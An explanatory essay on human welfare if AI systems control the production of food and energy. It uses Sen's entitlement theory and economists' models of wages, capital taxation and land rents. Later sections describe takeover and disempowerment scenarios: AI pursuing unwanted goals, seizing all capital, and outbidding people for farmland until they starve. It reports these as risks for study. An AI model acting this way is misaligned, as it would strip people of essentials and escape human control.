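# Human welfare when AI systems control the production of food, energy and other essentials

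## How people can starve while there is food

Essentials are the goods people cannot survive long without: food, water and energy, together with the land and transport that supply them. Most people today get these by earning a wage to buy them or by farming. Artificial intelligence (AI) may change that. Economists and AI researchers have begun to study a future of AI-run production, in which AI systems make the operating decisions on farms, in power plants and along supply routes, whoever owns them. Output might be very large, but that would not by itself ensure that people received what they need.

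The world's food supply reached 3,016 kilocalories per person per day in 2023, the first year above 3,000, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*. An average person needs somewhat more than 2,000. Yet about 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, faced hunger in 2025, and 2.69 billion could not afford a healthy diet, according to UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). Hunger has fallen for three years running. Part of the gap is regional, because Africa's supply is only 2,556 kilocalories per person per day. But even that would cover most people's needs if everyone got an equal share, and one African in five is hungry.

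### Famine and its two explanations

Hunger on this scale can last for decades without a famine. In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) distinguished between a low usual level of food consumption, a downward trend in consumption, and a sudden collapse. Famines mostly involve a sudden collapse, which can happen even in a country where the average diet is improving.

Many governments and aid agencies use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC (2025), which classifies an area as in famine when at least one household in five has an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. FEWS NET (2024), a famine early-warning network, includes deaths that follow from malnutrition and disease in that rate, as well as deaths from hunger itself. A household can reach the IPC's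 catastrophe level while its area falls short of famine, so people can starve where no official has declared a famine. In November 2026 two UN agencies named 16 places where they expected hunger to worsen significantly within six months. Schoenthaler (2026) reports in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* that Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen were in the most danger. The agencies blamed conflict, displacement, economic hardship and extreme weather, and did not list a world shortage of food as a cause.

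The older explanation of famine, called food availability decline, is that drought, flood or a loss of imports reduces the supply of food per person, and some people no longer get enough. Sen accepted that this happens, but argued that nobody can tell from the total supply who will starve. "Starvation is the characteristic of some people not having enough food to eat," he wrote, and a shortage is only one possible cause.

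Sen's own explanation is entitlement failure, which means that a group can no longer get enough food to survive, whatever the total supply. Even when a bad harvest starts a famine, the people who starve are those whose own crops failed or who can no longer afford the higher price, while others go on eating. Sen doubted that any famine had ever starved every group in a country. His main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which scholars still argue about. Nearly forty years after the book, Sen (2019) repeated in *The Political Economy of Hunger* that food can be plentiful in a country where many people have no means of getting it.

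### What a person can command

The economist S. R. Osmani defines Sen's terms most clearly in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (1993). A person's endowment is everything they legally own to start with, including labour power, land, tools, animals, savings and skill, as well as membership of a community, such as citizenship of a country that pays benefits. Their entitlement is the set of all the bundles of goods they could legally obtain by using that endowment. It is a set because people have choices. For example, a peasant with a field can grow rice and eat it, grow jute and sell it, or leave the field and work for wages. The term "entitlement" does not imply anything about what people deserve.

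Sen calls the link between a person's endowment and their entitlement the exchange entitlement mapping. Roughly, it consists of the rates at which people can turn what they have into what they want, such as crop yields, wages, prices and the level of unemployment benefit. Sen writes it as a budget in the simplest case, a market with fixed prices. Someone with endowment *x* can have any bundle of goods *y* that costs no more than *x* would sell for, or *p·y ≤ p·x*, where *p* is the list of prices.

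Sen's "starvation set" contains the endowments that cannot yield enough food by any route. A person can fall into it by losing part of their endowment, as when a farmer sells land or an animal dies. A person who has lost nothing can also fall into it if the set grows. If the price of rice doubles, a labourer who is as able to work as last month and earns the same wage may no longer be able to afford enough food.

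Osmani points out that an entitlement depends only on the endowment and the mapping, so if it shrinks, one of them must have changed. This follows from the definitions, not from evidence about famines. To learn about a given famine, researchers have to ask whose endowment shrank or which rate changed. Sen presented entitlement as a general framework for such questions.

In a market economy with private property there are, on Sen's account, four basic legal ways to come by food:

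- growing it, with land, tools and labour that one owns or hires;
- buying it, by trading something one owns, such as savings, cattle or cloth;
- working for it, by selling one's labour for a wage or a share of the crop;
- being given it, through inheritance, a gift or a payment from the state.

Each of these rests on some earlier claim. In Sen's example, a man owns a loaf of bread because he bought it with money he got from selling a bamboo umbrella. He owned the umbrella because he had made it from bamboo on his own land, and he owned the land because he had inherited it from his father. Other people have to accept his claim at every step.

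A pension or an unemployment benefit is part of a person's entitlement because the recipient has a legal claim to it. Osmani leaves charity out of the mapping because, although giving bread to a beggar is legal, the beggar has no claim to the bread until he receives it. The distinction matters because, Sen argued, rich countries escape famine through social security, which guarantees everyone a minimum, and not through high average incomes. Given the high unemployment when he wrote, he expected that without those payments Britain and the United States would have widespread starvation and possibly a famine. That prediction can't be tested, but a high average income doesn't help someone who has no income and no claim on anyone else's.

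Sen also noted limits to his approach. It covers only legal means of getting food, so it leaves out looting and, more generally, starvation caused by force. It also leaves out people who could eat but will not, for instance because the food is unfamiliar. Finally, it deals only with starvation, although epidemics cause many famine deaths and, in some famines, most of them.

### When wages and food prices both fall

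For a group of people who live by selling one thing, Sen reduces all this to a short formula:

*maximum food = quantity sold × its price ÷ price of food*

A weaver sells cloth, and a labourer sells days of work at a daily wage. The food exchange rate is the price of what a group sells divided by the price of food. It measures how much food one unit of cloth or one day's labour will buy. For people who eat what they grow, the two prices are the same and cancel out, so the most food they can have is their crop.

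People who eat what they grow suffer what Sen calls a direct entitlement failure if their crop fails. A trade entitlement failure affects people who must sell something in order to eat. Osmani's example is a fisherman who lives on rice. He may be unable to buy enough of it because he has lost his boat, caught too little, or found that fish has become cheap relative to rice. Some people are vulnerable to both kinds of failure, like the Ethiopian herders who eat part of what their animals produce and sell animals to buy grain.

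Whether people can get food depends as much on how they earn it as on how poor they are. A sharecropper, who farms another person's land for a share of the grain, can eat that share whatever the price of grain. An equally poor labourer on the next farm is paid in money, so he can buy less grain if its price rises faster than his wage.

People can starve while there is food because markets respond to purchasing power. A hungry person with nothing to sell adds nothing to demand, so traders have no commercial reason to bring him food. Sen found that some food left the Ethiopian province of Wollo during the famine of 1973, which did not surprise him because buyers elsewhere could pay. When one group grows richer and eats more, it can also raise food prices for everyone, leaving people whose wages have not risen with less to eat. Purchasing power affects how food is used outside famines too. In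 2023, about 35% of the world's cereals went to animal feed, according to the FAO, while hundreds of millions of people were hungry.

An invented example shows what the formula implies for a worker whom machines can replace. He earns 100 coins a day, a meal costs 5 coins, and he and his wife need six meals a day between them. When machines take over most of what he does, his wage falls by 90%. The same machines make food cheaper, and whether his wage still buys six meals depends on how far the price falls.

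| | Day's wage | Price of a meal | Meals a day's wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 5.00 | 20 |
| Wage falls 90%, food prices fall 50% | 10 | 2.50 | 4 |
| Wage falls 90%, food prices fall 95% | 10 | 0.25 | 40 |

If the price of food halves, the wage buys a fifth of what it did, and the couple go hungry even though food is cheaper. Prices would have to fall by two thirds for them to get their six meals, and by 90% for the wage to buy as much food as it used to. If prices fall by 95%, it buys twice as much as before. These figures assume that he still finds work every day. If nobody hires him at any wage, the quantity in the formula is zero, and he can't buy food however little it costs.

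One of the main disagreements among writers on this future is therefore whether wages or food prices will fall faster. One reason to expect the two to move apart is that producing food takes land as well as machines, and the supply of land can't grow much. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models people who buy one good that automation makes ever cheaper and another, such as land, whose supply is fixed. In the model, the rent on land rises only if people spend less in total on the automated good, which leaves them more to spend on land. If they buy so much more of the automated good at the lower price that their total spending on it rises, the rent falls.

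Song also derives each person's share of the scarce good. Once demand for the automated good has settled, that share is a weighted average of the person's share of purchasing power and share of ownership. If the two count equally, someone with half the average purchasing power and no land gets a quarter of the average amount. The model does not represent wages explicitly, so we cannot use it to tell whether the worker in the example eats, but it is a reason to consider what he owns as well as what he earns.

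### Three degrees of AI control

The safety of each source of food depends on how much the AI controls. At the lowest level of control, people make the decisions, and a farm manager or grid engineer uses AI to forecast, plan or steer machines. Wages are then the source most at risk, because employers may hire fewer people or pay them less. Someone who farms, has savings or draws a pension still has those sources of food. A weaver who sells his own cloth may earn less, however, if machine-made cloth lowers its price.

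When AI runs production for human owners, the AI makes the operating decisions and the owners keep the output. Many people may then find no buyers for their labour, and could buy food only if they had something else to sell, such as land or shares. Growing food also becomes harder wherever the owners of the machines can outbid small farmers for land, water and fuel. People without property would then depend on charity or state support. A state that taxes the owners and pays benefits can give people a legal claim to support, which charity does not. Humans still control the courts and police at this stage, so people can rely on that claim as long as governments choose to enforce it.

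Independent AI is AI that acts on goals of its own and no longer needs human labour or permission to keep producing. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes something close to it, human-level systems that can pursue high-level goals by making and carrying out long-term plans. Salib and Goldstein expect that, by default, such systems will have goals that people do not want. A system could fit their description and still depend on people to repair its power lines, which would give people some leverage over it. An AI that did not depend on people would put all four sources of food at risk together, because every link in Sen's chain of claims needs someone to accept it. Sen wrote, "The law stands between food availability and food entitlement," thinking of famines in which the state protected well-stocked shops from the starving. With independent AI, the worry is the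 opposite, that nobody could enforce a person's legal right to a field, a bank balance or a pension.

Optimists expect people to live well as owners and citizens even if AI comes to hold most of the wealth and power, and *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes such a peaceful loss of human influence. Others expect markets to price people out of essentials. Korinek, in *The economics of transformative AI*, recalls that for most of history land limited production and people were disposable, that industry reversed this, and that AI may reverse it again. The bleakest view is that people will eat only while someone needs or fears them. In the bargaining model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the share that people get by agreement never rises as the AI grows more independent. The three views differ on whether food prices will fall faster than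 wages, who will own the land and the machines, whether people could feed themselves without AI, and whether a legal claim to food would survive once the claimant had nothing to offer or withhold.

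## The view that owners and citizens will be well supplied

Optimists can accept that AI will do almost every job better than people and still expect people to eat well. People might keep earning wages, live on what they own, or receive a share of AI's earnings from the state. These are three of Sen's four legal ways to get food, and the fourth is growing it.

### Wages when AI is better at everything

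In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that "AI may someday get better than humans at every conceivable task" but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's.

The argument rests on comparative advantage, which economists first used to explain trade between countries. Each person has a comparative advantage in whatever they do best relative to the other things they could do. Even someone who is worse than everyone else at everything has one. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from deals.

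Smith compares AI's position to the venture capitalist's. AI runs on computing power, which is limited at any moment, while human brains and muscles use none of it. Whoever controls the computing power has to choose between uses, and the opportunity cost of each use is what the best alternative would have earned.

In Smith's example, which he reposted in his newsletter, Noahpinion, in 2026, a certain amount of computing power can do $1,000 worth of doctoring or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour. A human doctor produces $200 of value in that hour, and less at anything else. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, but less than $1,200 if the AI sees the patient. So the human keeps the job, although the AI is five times better at it. Smith adds that if AI raised average output to $10 million a person, rich customers would happily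 pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor.

Comparative advantage ensures that the doctor has something to sell, but not that her pay will buy enough food. In the example, the price of computing power limits what she can charge. While the AI's hour costs $2,000, she can charge the full $200 that her own hour is worth. If the price fell to $500, a clinic could get $200 worth of doctoring from the AI for $100, so it would have no reason to pay her more than $100 an hour. At $50, she would earn at most $10. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* summarises similar results from other economists' models, in which wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces the worker once AI can do every task.

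Smith replied to readers who expected very cheap computing that a richer society would also want more of it. He argued that new uses would keep pushing up the price, so the opportunity cost would never fall to zero. That is a reason to expect some wage, but how large a wage depends on how fast demand grows relative to the supply of chips, and Smith estimates neither. He also cites a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages drop suddenly, but not to zero, when machines take over the last task.

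Smith himself acknowledges the main exception. Comparative advantage doesn't protect people if AI is limited by something they also need, such as energy, rather than by computing power. If anyone could make more computing power just by using more energy, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. In that case, Smith wrote, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor vehicle arrived, but they took up city land and human care that had become worth more in other uses, so their owners had them slaughtered.

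In 2024 Smith thought it unlikely that people would starve because of AI's demand for energy. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be holding back the supply of chips. He also expected most governments to limit AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, rather than let people starve.

Two years later, Smith gave the exception more weight in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (2026), calling competition for scarce natural resources the real point of the original essay. Data centres already use more than 7% of US electricity. Smith opposes a sudden ban on building them because he thinks their construction is keeping the American economy growing. For the long run, he suggests either sharing out the income from AI or reserving enough natural resources for people. Both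 require government action, so even the argument from wages depends on the state.

### Living on property

The economist Robin Hanson made the case for property in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would like to share the future with, most wanted weak ones that people could easily kill. Experts at a workshop wanted robots with the right values. Hanson thought both groups were focused on the wrong thing, and compared the choice to choosing a country to move to. People would want a place that valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and protected them from theft and violence. Few would look for a country whose inhabitants were sickly and stupid, or study surveys of the inhabitants' values.

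Hanson wants robots to be as capable as possible while they are only somewhat more capable than people, because capable partners are worth more in trade. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be like retirees, with few skills that anyone wants to buy. Hanson says of robots at that stage that "we mostly care that they are law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". People could then live on what he calls their "retirement income", which should buy them a comfortable, though perhaps not central, place in a very rich world.

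Hanson adds the important condition that the robots should use the same law among themselves as they use with people. He does not explain why this would help. Presumably, robots that relied on property law to settle their own disputes would have reason to respect human owners' property even if they did not care about people, because making an exception for human owners would put the robots' own property at risk.

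The retirement income can grow even as people's share of total output shrinks. If output grows a thousandfold while their share falls from 100% to 1%, people as a whole have ten times as much income as before. Whether any one person has more depends on what that person owns, and most people own very little.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel give figures for American inequality in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for stocks. The table shows how publicly traded stock was distributed among households in 2023. The last column is calculated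 from the other two.

| Households, by wealth | Share of public stock | Average holding, where the national average is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.02 |

Dividends would have to grow fiftyfold before a typical household in the poorer half received as much from its shares as the average household receives now. Hanson envisions growth on that scale, so a small holding could be enough to live on. But a household with no shares would receive no dividends, however much they grew.

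Many people without shares own a home, and real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel think owning a home will do little to help these people. An ordinary house isn't used to make robots, chips or energy, and its price depends mostly on an ageing building and on being near other people. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Small savers are also increasingly unable to invest in the fastest-growing firms. Private companies, whose shares the public can't buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

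Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become more concentrated after full automation. Until now, capital and labour have needed each other. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer adds less than the first two. As owners accumulated capital, their returns therefore fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit on inequality. The rich also save more of their income and have access to better investments, so their share of wealth would grow each year. Even if everyone saved equally and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Without heavy redistribution, "approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest" when the change comes, or to their heirs.

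These are forecasts of inequality, and people with a tiny share of an enormous output may still eat well. But they show that the retirement income Hanson describes would at present leave out a large part of the population, even in a rich country. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive global tax on capital. They think it would be easier to justify than today's taxes on earnings, because society would no longer need to reward hard work and people tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

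### Sharing out the income from capital

A state could tax the owners of capital, or it could make everyone an owner. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare these and several other policies in a single model. Production in the model has two inputs:

*Y = F(K, S)*, where *S = G(H, AI)*

Output *Y* depends on physical capital *K* and cognitive work *S*. Capital includes robots and the chips that AI runs on. Cognitive work is the thinking that directs the machines, and both people (*H*) and AI can supply it. Capital and cognitive work are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other.

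While AI is only a tool, or while some essential tasks still need a person, human thought is the scarce input, and people keep a stable share of income in the long run however much AI there is. Once AI can do every essential cognitive task, cognitive work becomes plentiful because software can run on any suitable hardware, and output depends on how many machines and chips there are. Buyers pay most for what is scarce, so physical capital's share of income rises towards 100%, while the shares of human work and AI software fall towards zero.

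In a simple case of the formula, where the two inputs have equal weight and are fairly strong complements (*θ* = −1 in the paper's notation), capital's share of income is *S/(K + S)*. In the table, capital stays fixed at one unit while AI adds cognitive work.

| Cognitive work | Output | Capital's share of income | Total pay for cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 90% | 0.18 |
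| 99 | 1.98 | 99% | 0.02 |

Output almost doubles, but total pay for cognitive work falls by 96%, and people receive only part of the remaining 4%. If investors built machines as fast as AI added cognitive work, capital's share of income would level off below 100%. People's share would still shrink, because AI would do nearly all the cognitive work. Growiec and colleagues note that manual workers might do better for a time if robots took longer to develop than software.

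Inequality rises in the model because everyone has one brain, but a person can own any amount of capital and leave it to their children. As income moves from work to capital, the distribution of income comes to match the distribution of capital.

The proposals differ mainly in where the money comes from. Universal basic capital gives every citizen a stake in the capital stock and a right to its earnings. Under the other proposals, the state collects money and pays it out equally as a universal basic income.

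| Policy | Source of the money | Effect on inequality once AI does all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Citizens' own stakes | Makes both ownership and income more equal |
| Capital tax | Earnings of machines and chips | Makes income more equal, but not ownership |
| Robot and computing permits | Firms that want to build either | Similar to a capital tax |
| Energy or land tax | Users of energy, owners of land | Probably makes income more equal, with less certainty |
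| Consumption tax | Everyone's spending | Makes income more equal, but by less |
| Token tax | Use of AI models, by amount of text | None in the long run |

The ranking follows from the income shares, because a tax can keep funding a basic income only if it falls on something that keeps earning. A token tax would raise money at first, but it falls on software, whose share of income shrinks towards zero. A consumption tax falls on spending from every kind of income, not just capital, and it would miss output that AI systems used for purposes other than human consumption. Land can't move abroad to escape a tax, but natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. The permits come from a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which governments would cap the total number of robots and chips, auction the right to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Growiec and colleagues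 treat this as a capital tax that is harder to evade, because firms have to pay before they build.

They prefer universal basic capital to a capital tax for practical reasons. A stake grows with the capital stock, whereas a government has to keep raising a basic income, and the owners of capital would lobby to slow the increases. Owners can also avoid a capital tax by hiding their capital or moving it abroad. But citizens must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. In Sen's terms, universal basic capital adds property to a person's endowment, while a person receives a basic income only as a citizen of a state that pays it.

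The model ranks policies by how much they reduce inequality, not by whether everyone can eat. By that measure, an equal payment to everyone changes nothing unless the tax that funds it narrows the gaps between incomes. But the payment may keep a person with no other income alive. To prevent hunger, it must cover the price of food, and in the early stages a consumption tax might fund that as well as a capital tax would.

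Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, recommend taxing consumption first. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, so a fall in labour income would reduce revenue just as more people needed help. They advise against taxing AI's chips and robots in the short term, and compare a tax on computing power with taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Their advice changes for a later stage, when AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest almost everything. Such companies might report little taxable profit, so governments might have to tax the companies' accumulated resources instead. Korinek and Lockwood therefore disagree with Growiec and colleagues largely about timing.

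Proposals of this kind have support from the public and from at least one AI company. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and give every citizen a stake. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also warned that the gains might go to a small number of firms like itself. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that most Americans think AI firms should hand over half their stock.

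### What these arguments assume

This view depends on property and tax law continuing to work. Capital is already hard to tax because its owners can invest elsewhere, and Trammell and Patel expect it to become harder. Suppose an investor with equal amounts in two countries puts all new money into the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5% a year, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100%, which very fast growth might make possible, this takes a year. Voters also need to keep enough power to maintain the tax. Some scholars think that democracy spread because industry gave workers economic power, and that it could fade when they lose that power. Trammell and Patel reply that people who are not needed for production may still have the ability to do enough damage to demand a say in government.

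Even where the law holds, it may not help the people who most need it. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, a country's people fare the same whether capital income goes to foreign owners or to independent AI, because they can't spend it in either case. A dividend for Americans would do nothing for the one African in five who is hungry. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive, but Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this. They say redistribution between countries would then be even more valuable than it is today, and even more utopian.

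The view also depends on AI staying aligned, meaning that it keeps acting as people intend. Growiec and colleagues consider a future in which AI keeps its own earnings but respects human property. The human economy then survives, but its share of the total economy shrinks towards zero because the AI economy grows much faster. In another future they consider, the two economies compete for energy, land or minerals, and the AI seizes all the capital. The AI would then decide people's incomes, which could be zero, and "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant". Hanson's condition is weaker, because his robots have to obey the law but need not share human values. The bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* casts doubt on whether robots would keep obeying the law once people had no leverage.

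Finally, essentials have to stay cheap relative to total output. Growiec and colleagues mention that machines need land and energy, but leave both out of their model. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists energy, land and minerals among the things that may stay scarce even when intelligence is abundant. If people had 1% of a thousandfold output, they could buy ten times as much of anything whose price had not changed. But they would be bidding for farmland against owners with the other 99%. Trammell and Patel think that natural resources may keep earning a small share of income for a long time, but that the share will presumably rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. A basic income tied to the earnings of machines would then fall behind the price of land and the food grown on it. Smith's other suggestion, reserving natural resources for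 people, would avoid this problem.

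## The view that people will be priced out of food, land and energy

Like the optimists, some economists and AI researchers expect enormous output, but they think many people might be unable to afford food. They argue that wages will fall to the cost of the computing power that can replace a worker, and that firms run by AI will then bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, which food production also needs. Smith's exception, in which the owners of AI outbid other people for energy, is a short version of the second claim.

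### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives the first step from two assumptions: AI can eventually do any job if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, does not. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it too. The wage of a person who competes with AI then settles at

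*wage = A × CEU*

Here *CEU* ("compute-equivalent units") is the computing power needed to replace the worker at the hardest task they do, and *A* is what one unit of computing power adds to output. As with the doctor in Smith's example, no employer would pay a worker more than that computing power would add to output. People in supplementary jobs that AI doesn't do earn less than this limit, since firms would automate those jobs if wages were higher.

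Labour's share of income can't exceed people's share of total computing power, counting brains and machines together. If machines had 99 times as much computing power as people, workers would get at most 1% of income. The world is still far from that point. Restrepo estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers about 10²¹, so the computers equal between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. But an AI may need much less computing power than a brain to do a particular job, so the pay for that job could fall much sooner.

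Workers can receive a smaller share of income without being paid less. Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AI, even though some groups of workers lose. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce there what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, workers end up where they add most to output, so their total pay outside the zone can't be lower than what they would earn inside it.

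The proof requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. A village that farmed without AI would still need land, water and fuel, and would have to outbid AI firms for them. In that case, Restrepo writes, "the logic breaks down". He expects the damage to be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own the land. That is true of people as a whole, but a labourer who owns no land could earn a lower wage and pay a higher rent.

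The first step also depends on how much computation physical work takes. Walking and handling objects feel easy to people but require enormous amounts of computation from machines, which is known as Moravec's paradox. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people could keep physical jobs, and a share of income, for a long time if those jobs take enough computation. They would keep them forever only if computing power stopped growing or machines could never do the work.

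### How much land a wage can rent

Korinek and Suh, whose model Smith cited in defence of wages, also worked out what happens when land is scarce. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages depend on how fast automation makes workers easier to replace compared with how fast investment gives them more machines to work with. If machines can do every task within five years, wages collapse after about three. If there are always enough tasks that only people can do, wages can rise for ever.

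The second result changes when production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, minerals or sunlight. The shortage limits how much machinery is worth building, so automation eventually wins the race however many human tasks remain. In one simulation the fixed input earns 10% of income and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. A worker then earns the same as a machine that does the same work:

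*wage = 0.9 × A × (M / (K + L))^0.1*

*rent = 0.1 × A × ((K + L) / M)^0.9*

*K* is the number of machines, *L* the number of workers, *M* the amount of land and *A* the level of technology. The table applies these formulas to a growing number of workers and machines on the same land, with each starting value set to 1.

| Workers and machines together | Wage | Rent on land | Land that a day's wage can rent |
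|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 501 | 0.001 |

The wage only halves when measured in ordinary goods, but it falls to a thousandth of its earlier level when measured in land. In this model, a general improvement in technology raises wages and rents by the same proportion, so it does not change the last column or help workers compete for land. Food prices would probably rise less than land prices, because farmers could use more machines, fertiliser and greenhouses on fewer hectares.

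Korinek and Suh also model an economy in which AI speeds up research. In that model, wages first fall and then grow explosively along with output. They think faster research and fixed inputs are both real forces and that fixed inputs will probably limit growth in the end, but they have no model that combines the two.

### Wages below subsistence

The best-known forecast of this kind is Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI. It treats AI that can do every job as a huge increase in the supply of labour. Computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would take an enormous effort. If workers multiply much faster than the railways and factories they use, each extra worker adds less to output and wages fall.

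Barnett does not think this settles the matter, because AI could also build infrastructure faster and improve technology. He finds it plausible that wages will rise for many years after AI can do every job, but he is pessimistic about the long run. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Technology must therefore stop improving at some point. After that, land and energy limit production, and each additional AI worker pushes wages down.

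For most of history, population growth similarly held wages near subsistence, because farmers could not raise their yields as fast. But wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers starved and employers had to pay the scarcer survivors more. AI workers would remove that lower limit, because they need only enough energy to run and their numbers could keep growing even at a wage too low to feed a person.

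He guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He did not calculate these odds. He is "not arguing that humans will starve to death", since people could live on dividends, state benefits or charity. His argument about physical limits supports the longer forecast better than the shorter one, because he thinks technology is still far from those limits. A crash within 20 years would more likely come from a shortage of railways, factories and other things that people and machines can eventually build.

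### When machines become the main customers

Low wages would not make food more expensive unless someone else wanted the land and energy for another purpose and could pay more for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how AI systems could become that buyer without rebelling or plotting against people. American consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. Firms grow, ship and sell coffee because people have wages to spend on it. If AI did the work, the wages would stop, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want.

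Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer, but their share of the economy shrinks and they have little say in what it produces. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because serving AI is more profitable. Prices of goods that take a lot of land or energy would rise first, and some necessities might later disappear from the market. Entertainment such as virtual worlds could remain almost free, because it takes mainly computing, even for people who can't afford enough food.

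The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a similar process industrial dehumanization. Farming, healthcare and education serve people, and machines have no use for most of what they produce. Mining, power generation, chip-making and robotics can also serve machines. Once AI runs enough of these industries for their firms to supply one another, the firms can grow without human workers or customers. The industries that serve people then shrink relative to the rest and lose the competition for resources. People could die from the resulting pollution or conflict as well as from a lack of resources.

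Critch thinks this could happen even if AI systems obey their owners, because some owners would not mind if machines replaced humanity. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate this change and to gain power from it until they too die. He puts the chance of human extinction by this route at about 50%, mostly through decisions made in the 2030s, in addition to a 35% chance that people die out after losing control of an early AI system. Few economists would make such an extreme forecast. Most people with money or power want to stay alive, so a small minority would have to prevail over them, or the majority would have to notice too late. Critch proposes protecting and strengthening the industries that serve people.

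The economist Tyler Cowen objected to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. His objection assumes that people will own AI systems and therefore control them. If he is right, every bid for farmland ultimately comes from a human owner, and owners as a group can feed themselves, though people who own nothing could still go hungry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that many owners will let their systems act alone because this works better and because owners who refuse will lose to competitors. He expects most people to reach a point where they "cannot provide outputs that justify the physical inputs to sustain them".

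*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) illustrates the process with a fictional scenario. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and some countries grant them legal rights. In 2030 robots enter the workforce as legal persons and soon become the world's main producers and consumers. They also come to outnumber human voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest but lack the money and votes to stop it, and most of them starve within a few years after farming ends.

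The story is presented as a possibility to avoid, and it includes no prices or land areas. In it, people lose their political majority before they lose their farmland. A government that still answered to human voters could stop the conversion of farmland at any point, so machines could not take the land through high bids alone.

### A field of wheat or a field of solar panels

The following example of a farmer and a solar firm competing for a hectare of land uses round figures roughly in line with recent prices. The hectare produces four tonnes of wheat a year, which sell for $200 a tonne, or $800 in total. Seed, fuel, machinery and labour cost $600, so the farmer can pay up to $200 a year for the land. Under solar panels, the same hectare produces 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which a data centre buys for $40 each, or $40,000 in total. That is 50 times the revenue from wheat,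 but the panels, loans and upkeep cost $38,000, so the solar firm can pay up to $2,000 a year for the land.

To match that offer, the farmer has to earn $2,600 from four tonnes of wheat, or $650 a tonne. The table shows how the result changes with the price of electricity.

| Price of a megawatt-hour | Most the solar firm can pay for the hectare | Wheat price at which the farmer can match it |
|---|---|---|
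| $38 | $0 | $150 a tonne |
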